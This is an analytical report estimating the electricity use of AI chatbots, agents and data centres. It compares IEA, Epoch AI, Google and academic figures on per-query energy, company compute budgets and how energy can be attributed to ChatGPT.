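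Energy use per compute instance fell by about 20% a year for eight years. Forecasters who extrapolated from traffic accounted for the growth in demand but for almost none of this gain in efficiency. The finding rests on a model, however, because no government or agency compiles official statistics on the world's data centres, and Masanet and Lei said the data for Asia, and China in particular, needed to improve.

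The authors did not claim that the plateau would last. Koomey wrote that further efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of demand after 2018, provided that governments and industry kept pushing for efficiency. Demand doubled about every three years in the 2010s, and at that pace those gains would have been used up around 2021. Masanet and Lei also named AI as a kind of computing that might outpace the gains, and thought the world would need new computing, storage and cooling technology to avoid steep growth in electricity use later in the decade.

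### Whether data centres can repeat the 2010s

Critics say that the efficiency gains of the 2010s were largely one-off. A company can move an application off a half-empty server only once, and most of that move is over. According to Mytton, 74% of servers were already in hyperscale sites (cloud companies' very large facilities) or colocation sites (buildings shared by many customers) by 2023. Power usage effectiveness also cannot fall below 1.0. Taking a building from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by a quarter, but going from 1.2 to 1.0 would save only 17% of what remains. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) likewise describes efficiency gains that levelled off and overhead that stopped improving while demand climbed.

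The totals support the critics. Data centres' consumption was flat until 2018, but the IEA estimates that it grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024. It reached around 415 TWh in 2024 and grew by another 17% in 2025.

Data centers could still cut their total energy use by about a fifth if every site reached a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, down from the world average of 1.38. That would offset little more than one year's growth at the 2025 rate.

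One better reply from holders of the modest view is that the 12% growth covers all data centres, and much of it came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through the five years in question. Video, cloud storage and ordinary business computing must therefore account for a good part of the rise. This is correct and fits the arithmetic. But those who make this reply give up the original lesson of the 2010s, that computing can grow severalfold without using more electricity, and keep only the narrower claim that chatbots are a minor cause of the growth.

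They also argue that efficiency can keep improving even if the savings of the 2010s have run out. Those savings came mostly from using servers closer to capacity and from more efficient buildings, whereas AI's come from improvements to models, the software that runs them and chips. The IEA estimates that these improvements cut the energy used per task at least tenfold each year. De Vries replied in Physics Today that AI would grow fast enough to outweigh any remaining efficiency gains from hardware.

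Finally, demand for AI may grow more slowly than expected. Koomey told Physics Today in 2024 that the excitement over AI reminded him of the dot-com boom and of the 1990s, when companies laid far more optical fibre than they needed. He was "very skeptical" that AI would take over the whole economy. In the IEA's Headwinds scenario, companies adopt AI more slowly than expected, and efficiency gains offset most of the growth after 2030, much as they did in the early 2010s. But consumption still levels off at around 700 TWh, 44% above the 2025 figure. Although investors grew more cautious about AI in the second half of 2025, the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects that year and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026. Slower growth is possible, but a return to the flat consumption of the 2010s looks unlikely.

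### Queries that are not simple text

Another weakness of the arithmetic is that it covers only people asking questions and reading answers. The usual reply is that the IEA's figure of 1 Wh per query already allows for heavier queries, since it is about three times the published averages for text.

How many agent tasks an average of 1 Wh per query allows for depends on how much energy each task uses. The IEA estimates that an agent that reasons through four to six model calls uses about 50 Wh in the accelerators alone, and Ritchie doubles that to 100 Wh to cover the rest of the data centre. Both numbers are rough, and the IEA based its own on tests of a freely available model, so a commercial service might well use less. If an ordinary query uses 0.34 Wh, an average of 1 Wh allows for one such task in every 150 queries. If one query in ten were such a task, the average would be 10.3 Wh, and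 10 billion queries a day would use about 38 TWh a year, a quarter of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Ritchie calculates that someone who gives an agent four tasks an hour, six hours a day, uses 2.4 kWh a day, as much as one tumble dryer cycle and about 7% of the average American's daily electricity. She contrasts this with a hundred simple questions, which use about 30 Wh. Ten million people working with agents this way every day would use 8.8 TWh a year, more than twice the IEA's figure for all the world's searches.

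People who think chatbots add only modestly to energy use can answer that someone who runs agents all day is not using a chatbot in the ordinary sense, and that most people still type short questions into a free product. That is a fair description of mid-2026. But people who make this argument accept that machine learning's electricity use is rising quickly, and dispute only that chatbots are the reason.

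## The case that the growth comes mainly from other uses

People who hold the third position agree that a text query uses very little electricity and that machine learning's total use is large and growing. They conclude that something other than text chat must account for most of that total.

ChatGPT's text queries used about 0.31 TWh a year at their mid-2025 rate, while AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, or 500 times as much. In its April 2026 report, the IEA points out that leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new capacity, far more than text would need even at enormous scale. It infers by elimination that most of this capacity must be meant for other work, such as large-scale training, images and video, agents, and business uses that published figures leave out. It can't check this because no company has published a breakdown.

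In a June 2026 presentation, the IEA said that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The claim roughly holds up. At 0.34 Wh per reply, the 485 TWh data centres use in a year could power about 1.4 quadrillion replies, or some 650 a day for each of about six billion adults. At 200 words each, those would take around nine hours a day to read. Reading time therefore limits the growth of text chat, though the limit is high. Agents have no such limit, since they can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer.

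The same presentation also makes the weaker argument that the level of investment implies surging growth in uses such as agents. That investment may only show that companies expect such growth. If they are wrong, idle chips and cancelled projects will account for part of the gap. The elimination argument is therefore only as reliable as the estimates of how much electricity the other uses take.

### The gap inside one company

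OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in units of electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025. Taking the midpoint, and assuming that the machines drew 65% of that capacity on average (de Vries-Gao's assumption for AI hardware), OpenAI's electricity use in 2025 was roughly:

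1.25 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.65 ≈ 7.1 TWh

At 48%, the IEA's average for all data centres, it would be 5.3 TWh. Either way, ChatGPT's text queries are only 4% to 6% of it.

According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development. If electricity followed the same split, each used about 3.6 TWh, and text queries at 0.34 Wh each would account for less than a tenth of the electricity used to serve users.

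Part of the explanation could be that 0.34 Wh is too low. If ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts had used all of the 3.6 TWh, the average would have been 3.9 Wh per prompt. The true average must be lower, because OpenAI also sells its models directly to programmers and businesses. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the disclosed capacity presumably leaves out the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers, so the 7.1 TWh already excludes some business use. The remaining 3.3 TWh is some mixture of business customers, images, video, agents, idle machines and any underestimate of the energy per query, in proportions that nobody outside OpenAI knows.

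### Research and training

The other half of OpenAI's computing goes to building models. Companies report the computing used for this in dollars more often than in watt-hours. Dollars are a fair guide to energy use as long as an hour of computing costs about the same whatever it is for.

| Company and year | Research and development | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 71% |
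| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Epoch AI estimated the 2024 figures from press reports and the cost of training the models that OpenAI released. The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from its audited accounts, first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). *OpenAI财务数据* ("OpenAI's financial data"; 杨, 2026) gives the payments to Microsoft, which OpenAI booked partly as research and partly as cost of revenue. These payments exclude those to other suppliers and may cover more than computing, which could be why the research share is higher than the even split that Epoch AI reports. For Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Epoch AI took the training costs from press reports and worked out the serving cost from the company's profit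 margin.

Research thus took at least half of the computing at both companies. This seems to conflict with the IEA's judgement that the balance of AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference. Both can be right, because the IEA is describing the whole industry, most of which doesn't build leading models. Some research also consists of running models rather than training them, for instance to generate synthetic data. But for the companies that make the best-known chatbots, estimates of energy use still depend heavily on whether they include development.

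The training runs that people usually have in mind take up a small share of the research budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for its released models, roughly 10% of its research computing. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share was also below a quarter at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, according to Ostrovsky. If OpenAI's share was still 10% in 2025, its final runs would have used about 0.36 TWh that year, close to the 0.31 TWh for ChatGPT's text queries, and its other research would have used about 3.2 TWh.

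This is also why the size of a famous training run is a poor guide to a company's energy use. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Images, video and agents

Generating a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, according to the IEA, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. If a text reply uses 0.34 Wh, an image would use about 3.4 Wh, and a video that takes a thousand times as much energy as the text would use 340 Wh.

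Image generation cannot account for much of the gap. If one ChatGPT request in a hundred produced an image, the yearly total would rise by about a tenth, to 0.34 TWh. To use 10 TWh a year, people would have to generate about 8 billion images a day, three times the number of prompts that ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

Video is a stronger candidate. If one request in a thousand produced a video at 340 Wh, the videos would use as much electricity as all the text replies together. Using 10 TWh a year would take about 80 million such videos a day, which is a lot for 2025 but conceivable for a feature inside products with a billion users. The energy per video is so uncertain, though, that 10 TWh could mean 8 million long videos a day or 400 million short ones.

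AI answers inside search engines use little energy by comparison. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional search with a text reply would use less than 4 TWh.

Agents are the IEA's main explanation for future growth in electricity use. An agent that reasons uses around 50 Wh per task, counting only the accelerators. Agents explain less of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, because much of the growth in their use came later. Epoch AI describes an explosion of demand for coding and agentic work in 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter.

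### Computing outside the leading developers

The uses discussed so far are those of companies like OpenAI, but most of the world's AI computing happens elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s.

| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents in use | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
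| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| Everyone and everything else | 9.87 million | 62% |

The estimates for individual companies are uncertain, and the one for Google DeepMind could be from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five developers' share also depends on how quickly chips go into service. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running three months after its sale, which gives 16 million running. If it took six months, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers would have had about half.

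Some of the remainder is clearly unrelated to chatbots. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram. That is about 5% of the world total. If electricity use were proportional to computing, Meta's recommender systems would have used nearly 8 TWh in 2025, about 25 times as much as ChatGPT's text queries. Meta shifted its priorities towards leading AI models late in the year, so the share used for recommendations is probably lower now.

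Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing. It says that around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. By the same rough conversion, the cloud half uses 19 TWh. Some of Google's cloud customers run chatbots. Others work on pictures, speech, biology or robotics, where the techniques behind language models have also made programs much better. Smaller language-model companies, and people running freely available models on rented machines, account for another part of the 62%.

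The remainder also includes an unknown number of chatbots from second-tier companies, so not all of it counts as "other uses" in the sense the third position requires.

The growth figures for 2025 support this position. The world's stock of AI chips about tripled during the year, from roughly 7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents sold. OpenAI's use grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million, about a tenth of the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a fifth of the world's computing and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples, have about 40% after two and a half years. If that happens, it will be harder to argue that the growth is outside the companies that make chatbots, although much of the computing these companies are adding is for agents and coding.

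### Spare capacity

Planned data-centre capacity is larger than the average demand it will serve. By the IEA's figures, data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 but used an average of about 55 GW, 48% of the maximum. A comparison of a company's planned gigawatts with its queries should therefore use about half the planned figure. At the average rate, 10 GW of capacity would use about 42 TWh a year, compared with 88 TWh at full power.

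Halving a gap of 500 to 1 makes little difference, since it would still be 250 to 1. Idle machines also add little to the total, accounting for about 8% of the energy per prompt in Google's measurements for Gemini.

At the end of 2025, companies may have had 4 million H100-equivalents that they had bought but not yet switched on, the difference between the 20 million sold and the 16 million running. OpenAI's disclosures imply about 1.1 kilowatts of data-centre capacity for each H100-equivalent, so 4 million would need 4.4 GW. Running at 65% of that capacity, they would use about 25 TWh a year, but they used nothing before they were switched on. The IEA builds its totals from server shipments, so if its model counts electricity use from too early a date, its total for AI-focused data centres would be too high and the gap would be somewhat smaller than it looks.

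### Which electricity belongs to chatbots

How much of this to attribute to chatbots depends on the rule used, and the choice of rule changes the answer more than any correction so far. OpenAI's 7.1 TWh can serve as an example, with two invented figures added. Suppose that ChatGPT used three quarters of the serving electricity, with the rest going to programmers and businesses that buy the models directly, and that half of ChatGPT's share went to agents, images and video.

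| What is charged to ChatGPT in 2025 | Electricity | Share of OpenAI's total | Share of AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text queries at 0.34 Wh each | 0.31 TWh | 4% | 0.2% |
| All serving except agents, images and video | 1.3 TWh | 19% | 0.9% |
| All serving | 2.7 TWh | 38% | 1.7% |
| All serving and three quarters of final training runs | 2.9 TWh | 41% | 1.9% |
| All serving and three quarters of all research | 5.3 TWh | 75% | 3.4% |
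| Everything OpenAI does | 7.1 TWh | 100% | 4.6% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 23. (OpenAI's 4.6% of the electricity is lower than its 11% of the computing partly because the latter is a year-end figure and OpenAI tripled its capacity during the year. Newer chips also do more calculation per watt, and AI-focused data centres contain other equipment.)

One reason to count the energy used for research as part of ChatGPT's energy use is that the product could not exist without that research. The energy used to train a model can be spread over its uses, as an accountant spreads a factory's fixed costs over the goods it makes. But one more message causes no more training, so somebody who wants to know how much electricity their own question adds should leave training out. A government asking what happens when a hundred million more people take up chatbots should probably include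 some of it, since companies train larger models partly because they expect more users.

Much of OpenAI's research in 2025 was for products that it would sell in 2026 or later, to many more people. Dividing the 3.6 TWh used for research that year by that year's prompts gives 3.9 Wh per prompt. Dividing the research energy of 2024 by the prompts of 2025 gives about 1.8 Wh, because OpenAI had much less capacity in 2024. Both are well above the 0.6 Wh that Ostrovsky gives for a free-chatbot message. He must be attributing a much smaller part of the research to chat, which is defensible if most of it is aimed at agents and paying customers.

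The third position also depends on whether agents count as chatbots. OpenAI sells agents inside ChatGPT, and the person using one still types a message and gets a reply. If that makes agents chatbots, the IEA's forecast about "new modes" implies that chatbots will use far more electricity, which is the first position. If an agent that works alone for an hour is a different kind of product, the same forecast supports the third position.

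Companies might have built some of this even without the success of chatbots. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with setting off the boom, noting that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, but it doesn't think the leading developers are wholly responsible for what followed. Google was already using 10% to 15% of its electricity for AI in 2021, and companies such as Meta had their own reason to buy accelerators, since better recommendations sell more advertising.

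Most of the money for this growth came from sources other than chat subscriptions. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, so investors paid for most of its growth. According to the IEA, the large technology companies paid for their data centres mostly with cash from their existing businesses until recently, and now they are borrowing as well. Still, the number of ChatGPT users helped persuade investors to cover OpenAI's losses, and competition for those users was one reason Google and Meta spent money too.

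Anthropic is the best evidence that the boom no longer depends on consumer chat. About 85% of its revenue comes from business customers, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It plans to spend up to $567 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic is thus buying computing on the same scale as OpenAI, with few consumer subscribers by comparison. However, it might not have found such willing investors if ChatGPT had not come first.

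No data can settle how much smaller the industry would be if ChatGPT had failed. But a rule that counts all the electricity use chatbots caused covers much more than any row of the table, because it can include hardware that other companies bought for other purposes. If the success of chatbots caused even a tenth of the electricity use of AI-focused data centres in 2025, that is 15.5 TWh, more than twice what OpenAI used in total and 50 times what ChatGPT's text queries used.

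## How much energy one query uses

Nearly every estimate of ChatGPT's total energy use so far has relied on Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Other evidence comes from Google, which metered its own servers, and from researchers who calculated the energy from the machines' speed and power use. Their results agree fairly well for a short text reply but poorly for an agent's task. Calculating a yearly total requires the average energy over all queries, which is probably two or three times the figures people usually quote.

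### Google's measurement

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to Gemini is the best single piece of evidence, because Google measured machines that were answering real users. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model the Gemini app relies on, including those that classify messages and route them to other models. They measured each machine's power at its power supply and recorded how long the machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. They multiplied power by time to get each model's energy, added the building's overhead, and divided by the number of prompts the model had answered over a day or longer.

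Counting only the accelerators lowers Google's figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Also limiting the count to the most efficient data centres, to imitate a laboratory test on a fully loaded machine, lowers it by a further factor of 1.4, to 0.10 Wh.

A researcher who measures only the GPUs' energy use should multiply the result by about 1.7 to compare it with Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, and by more if the test kept the machine busier than a real service could. Google's figure excludes training, users' devices, outside networks, and all image and video prompts. It also excludes data-centre networks, whose share Google judged negligible. Google did not publish the length of the replies or the mix of models and chips, so readers cannot adjust the figure for a longer answer.

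Google's published figure for the median prompt is one model's average, not the median of individually measured prompts. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. Suppose a light model answers 40% of prompts at 0.1 Wh each, a medium one answers another 40% at 0.24 Wh, and a reasoning model answers the remaining 20% at 3 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.74 Wh. If the reasoning model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to 1.34 Wh, but the result of Google's method would not change.

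Google reports that the figure fell 33-fold in the year before the measurement, so it may have moved a good deal since.

### Other figures for a short reply

Altman's 0.34 Wh looks close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but he did not say what he counted. If he counted only the chips, applying Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy would raise his figure to about 0.58 Wh. He also called the 0.34 Wh an average without saying whether he meant the mean or a typical query.

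Epoch AI calculated its estimate of about 0.3 Wh per query in early 2025. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, used about 100 billion of its parameters for each token and ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The calculation was for a reply of 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The 0.6 Wh that Ostrovsky attributed to Epoch AI in July 2026 includes an unspecified amount of energy used in development, so the higher figure is not evidence that replies now take more energy.

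Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and adjusted them, as far as possible, to count the same parts of the system. The 33 estimates for a short chat reply range from 0.032 Wh, for an open model with eight billion parameters, to 3.3 Wh, which is de Vries's 2.9 Wh with cooling added. The five that describe the standard model in ChatGPT or Gemini, or a large commercial service in general, are between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

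The agreement among the five estimates is good evidence that an ordinary text reply used a few tenths of a watt-hour in 2025, but they agree less closely than they seem to. Two of them are for the same model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates 0.3 Wh for 500 tokens, while another research group estimates 0.42 Wh for 300 tokens, more than twice as much energy per token.

### Calculating energy from speed and power

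Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, set out the clearest method for estimating the energy of a query without access to a company's meters. The journal Joule published the paper in 2026. All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing. Their equation, before any allowance for future efficiency gains, is

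energy per query (Wh) = PUE × node power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. The tokens per second are the node's total for all the replies it is generating at once. Dividing a reply's length in tokens by that speed gives its share of the node's time, and the 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds into watt-hours.

Take DeepSeek-R1, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Oviedo and colleagues assume that it runs on ten H100 GPUs, which draw at most 12.5 kilowatts with the rest of the server. At 70% of that maximum, the usual level for a busy node, the power is 8.75 kilowatts. In a test with 500-token questions the node produced 1,300 tokens a second. For a 300-token reply and a PUE of 1.2:

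8.75 kW × 300 tokens ÷ 1,300 tokens per second = 2.02 kilowatt-seconds

2.02 × 1.2 ÷ 3.6 = 0.67 Wh

The reply uses less than a quarter of a second of the node's time. The user waits much longer because the node is generating many other replies at the same time.

The same calculation for the other large models in the study shows how much a query's energy use depends on the model's speed. All the speeds come from tests with 500-token questions and 2,000-token replies.

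| Model | Node power | Tokens per second | Energy for a 300-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 8.75 kW | 1,300 | 0.67 Wh |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (one published test) | 7.14 kW | 2,050 | 0.35 Wh |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (another test) | 7.14 kW | 3,662 | 0.19 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, 253 billion | 7.14 kW | 5,200 | 0.14 Wh |

The two tests of Llama 3.1 used the same number of GPUs and the same text lengths, but one ran 1.8 times as fast as the other. Much of the uncertainty in such calculations comes from the serving software.

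Oviedo and colleagues ran the equation 10,000 times, each time drawing a different reply length, power and PUE from plausible ranges. Half of the replies were shorter than 300 tokens and a few were very long. For the three models above 200 billion parameters, the median energy was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When they raised the median reply to 5,000 tokens, as a reasoning model might write, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

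The paper compared these estimates with measurements of the same open models from the ML.ENERGY benchmark. For the largest Llama model, the estimate was 0.39 Wh and the measurement was 0.21 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, a smaller model, the estimate was 0.06 Wh and the measurement was 0.11 Wh after an adjustment for number format. The method therefore seems accurate to within about a factor of two, with errors in both directions.

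The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, gives about 1 Wh per query for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh. The lower figure is more realistic because the benchmark serves one request at a time, which a commercial service would not do. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind overstate the energy of a query by a factor of 4 to 20.

Microsoft and Nvidia both have an interest in low figures, and many of the inputs come from Nvidia's published speed tests. But the inputs are public, so critics can rerun the calculation with slower speeds. The assumption that lowers the figure most is probably that the nodes are always busy, though Oviedo and colleagues allow for idle machines when they calculate totals.

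The equation also assumes that every question is 500 tokens long. That makes little difference for ordinary chat, but it can matter a lot for long inputs. In the same paper's speed tests, the largest Llama model's output fell from 3,662 tokens a second to 370 when it had to process 20,000 tokens before generating 2,000. At the same power, the energy for the reply rises from 1.3 Wh to about 13 Wh. The rule that replies matter far more than questions therefore doesn't hold when someone attaches a long report. Bahi estimates that a chat about a document of 10,000 tokens uses 2.9 Wh and one with 100,000 tokens of input uses 40 Wh, though the larger figure comes from a single source. Operators can save much of this energy by caching, which means storing the results for text the model has already processed.

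### From a typical query to a total

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that serving a billion ordinary queries would take 0.73 GWh a day. That is more than twice the 0.31 GWh you would get by multiplying their median of 0.31 Wh per query by a billion.

Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for running a whole fleet of machines, which combines 8% for changes in demand over the day, 10% for networks and 10% for spare machines. Removing it leaves 0.56 GWh, or a mean of 0.56 Wh per query. The mean is 1.8 times the median because some replies are much longer than 300 tokens and some models are much slower than others.

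If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh a day. The 900 million ordinary queries would use about 0.66 GWh of that, and the 100 million long ones would use just over 1 GWh, or about 60%.

Readers should be careful with one figure in the paper. Oviedo and colleagues write that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the scale of web search, would use around 1.2 TWh a year. This matches their improved scenario, in which efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times cut the energy for a billion queries to 0.33 GWh. The baseline gives more than twice as much:

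0.73 GWh × 10 × 365 days = 2.7 TWh a year

If a tenth of queries were long and efficiency did not improve, the total would be 6.2 TWh. The IEA's upper bound of 4 TWh for all the world's searches lies between these two results.

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated requests to four large models with designs based on recent open models. They estimated the energy of each request by multiplying the server's power by the time it needs to read the input and write the output. The median request used 0.297 Wh, but the mean was 0.797 Wh because the most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the energy. The top 1% alone used 23%.

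| Task | Median | Mean | One request in 20 uses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh | 1.04 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh | 1.70 Wh |
| Answer from retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh | 2.75 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh | 5.30 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh | 20.45 Wh |

Their median is close to those of Google and Microsoft, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they took the PUE range, the 31% fleet allowance and the 70% power level from Oviedo and colleagues. Their test of speed is more convincing. The simulated speed was within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of 13 published Nvidia benchmarks that they had not used to tune the model.

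At a university with 20,000 students, students and staff send about 17 million messages a year. If each message used the median of 0.297 Wh, the total would be 5.1 MWh. The full model gives 17.3 MWh, 3.4 times as much, nearly all because the mean energy per request is higher than the median. Extra model calls that users don't see, such as those an agent makes, account for only a factor of 1.13.

Extra model calls matter far more in the 2030 scenario. The university sends 65 million messages, which would use 19 MWh at the median, but the estimate is 287 MWh, about 15 times as much. Each message triggers 2.2 model calls on average, and each call uses about 2 Wh, nearly seven times the median, because agents feed long documents and the results of earlier steps back into the model. The calculation assumes today's efficiency, so the 287 MWh is not a forecast.

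These ratios depend on Garland and Heneghan's assumption that general chat makes up 20% to 40% of a university's requests, reasoning 12% to 25%, and deep problem solving 2% to 10%. Each percentage point of requests that moves from general chat to deep problem solving raises the mean by 0.05 Wh, so varying the share of deep problem solving across its range could shift the mean by about 0.4 Wh. A consumer chatbot probably has a lighter mix. If 90% of requests were general chat, 8% reasoning and 2% deep problem solving, the mean would be 0.47 Wh. The mean would be well above the median for almost any mix with a few heavy tasks, but the factors of 3.4 and 15 are only illustrations.

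From this evidence, the most reasonable estimate for a text chatbot in 2025 and 2026 seems to be a mean of roughly 0.5 to 1 Wh per message. Oviedo and colleagues' baseline implies 0.73 Wh, and the university model about 1 Wh per visible message. At those two rates, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would use between 0.7 and 0.9 TWh a year. That is two to three times the earlier estimate, but less than 1% of the energy AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

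### Reasoning models and agents

Estimates for heavier tasks vary much more widely. The IEA compared five kinds of task, counting the GPUs alone.

| Task | GPU electricity |
|---|---|
| Text reply, medium-sized model (70 billion parameters) | 0.05 Wh |
| Text reply, large model (235 billion parameters) | 0.31 Wh |
| Reply with reasoning, medium-sized model | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task of four to six model calls, without reasoning | 1.14 Wh |
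| The same agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh |

The medium-sized model is the same in both text rows, so switching reasoning on multiplies its energy by about 150. Oviedo and colleagues found only a 13-fold increase for long replies, and Bahi found a 14-fold increase. The absolute figures for a reasoning reply are closer together, at 3.9 Wh for Oviedo and colleagues, 4.7 Wh for Bahi and 7.6 Wh for the IEA. The IEA's ratio is larger mostly because its figure for a plain reply is so small. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's figure come from a single modelling study, so it is less independent than it looks.

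The IEA took its text figures from the AI Energy Score and scaled them up by the number of tokens to estimate the agent figures. If that benchmark overstates commercial energy use by a factor of 4 to 20, the 50 Wh figure would fall to between 2.5 and 12.5 Wh. It is unclear whether this correction applies, because the IEA's 0.05 Wh for a plain reply is already below Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for a model of the same size. The IEA describes the agent figures as a guide to the order of magnitude.

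Direct measurements of agents began to appear in 2026, but only for open models that researchers could run themselves. *AgentStop* (2026) reports tests in which a 30-billion-parameter coding model, running on consumer hardware, tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-Bench collection. A run could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 model calls. A failed run used about 3 Wh, nearly nine times as much as a failed attempt to answer a question from the web.

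The best available figure for commercial coding agents is Bahi's 150 Wh per delegated task (range 60 to 290 Wh), about 440 times his figure for a short chat reply. He describes the agent figures as the least certain in his database. They come from two people who counted the tokens in their own logs and multiplied them by an assumed energy per token. Their estimates for a whole coding session, 41 and 600 Wh, differ by a factor of about 15. Nobody has published measurements of a closed agent system.

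The energy per token is the weak point of these estimates. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of the text the model processes is already in its cache. Simon Couch, one of Bahi's two sources, assumed 39 Wh per million tokens for reading from the cache, 390 Wh for fresh input and 1,950 Wh for output. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reports measurements of a small open model on an older Nvidia GPU that convert to about 0.4, 8.5 and 269 Wh per million tokens, respectively. The table applies both sets of values to a hypothetical task in which a coding agent makes 50 calls and reads an average of 50,000 cached tokens per call.

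| Tokens processed | At Couch's assumed rates | At the rates measured on a small model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million from the cache | 98 Wh | 0.9 Wh |
| 200,000 of fresh input | 78 Wh | 1.7 Wh |
| 30,000 of output | 59 Wh | 8.1 Wh |
| Total | 234 Wh | 10.7 Wh |

The totals differ by a factor of 22. Some of that difference is real, since commercial models are larger and the measured rates count only the GPU's energy. But the rates also divide the energy differently. At Couch's rates, reading from the cache is the largest item, while on the small model output takes three quarters of the total. Zeke Hausfather, the other person behind Bahi's figures, tried values for the energy of a cached token from 1% to 25% of that of a fresh one, and this choice produced most of the range in his estimates. On the small model, a cached token used about 4% as much energy as a fresh one.

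Failed attempts also use energy. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the energy of all attempts by the number that succeed. If each attempt uses 3 Wh and one in three succeeds, each completed task uses 9 Wh. An agent that uses little energy per token can therefore use a lot per completed task if it often fails.

CLEER is the most ambitious attempt to cover current commercial models. The Sustainable AI Group, which helps companies account for their AI emissions, released it in September 2026. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models and matched each closed model to the open ones that behaved most like it. It estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy agent session more than 100 times as much. Energy use for the same task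 can vary more than 30-fold between models, and newer leading models showed no clear tendency to use less.

These are also estimates, and CLEER's designers calibrated them against the few figures that companies have disclosed, so they are not an independent check on Google's. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens, so the comparison leaves out differences in how much the models write. A session is also a larger unit than a query, so the 27-fold ratio is not directly comparable with Bahi's 440.

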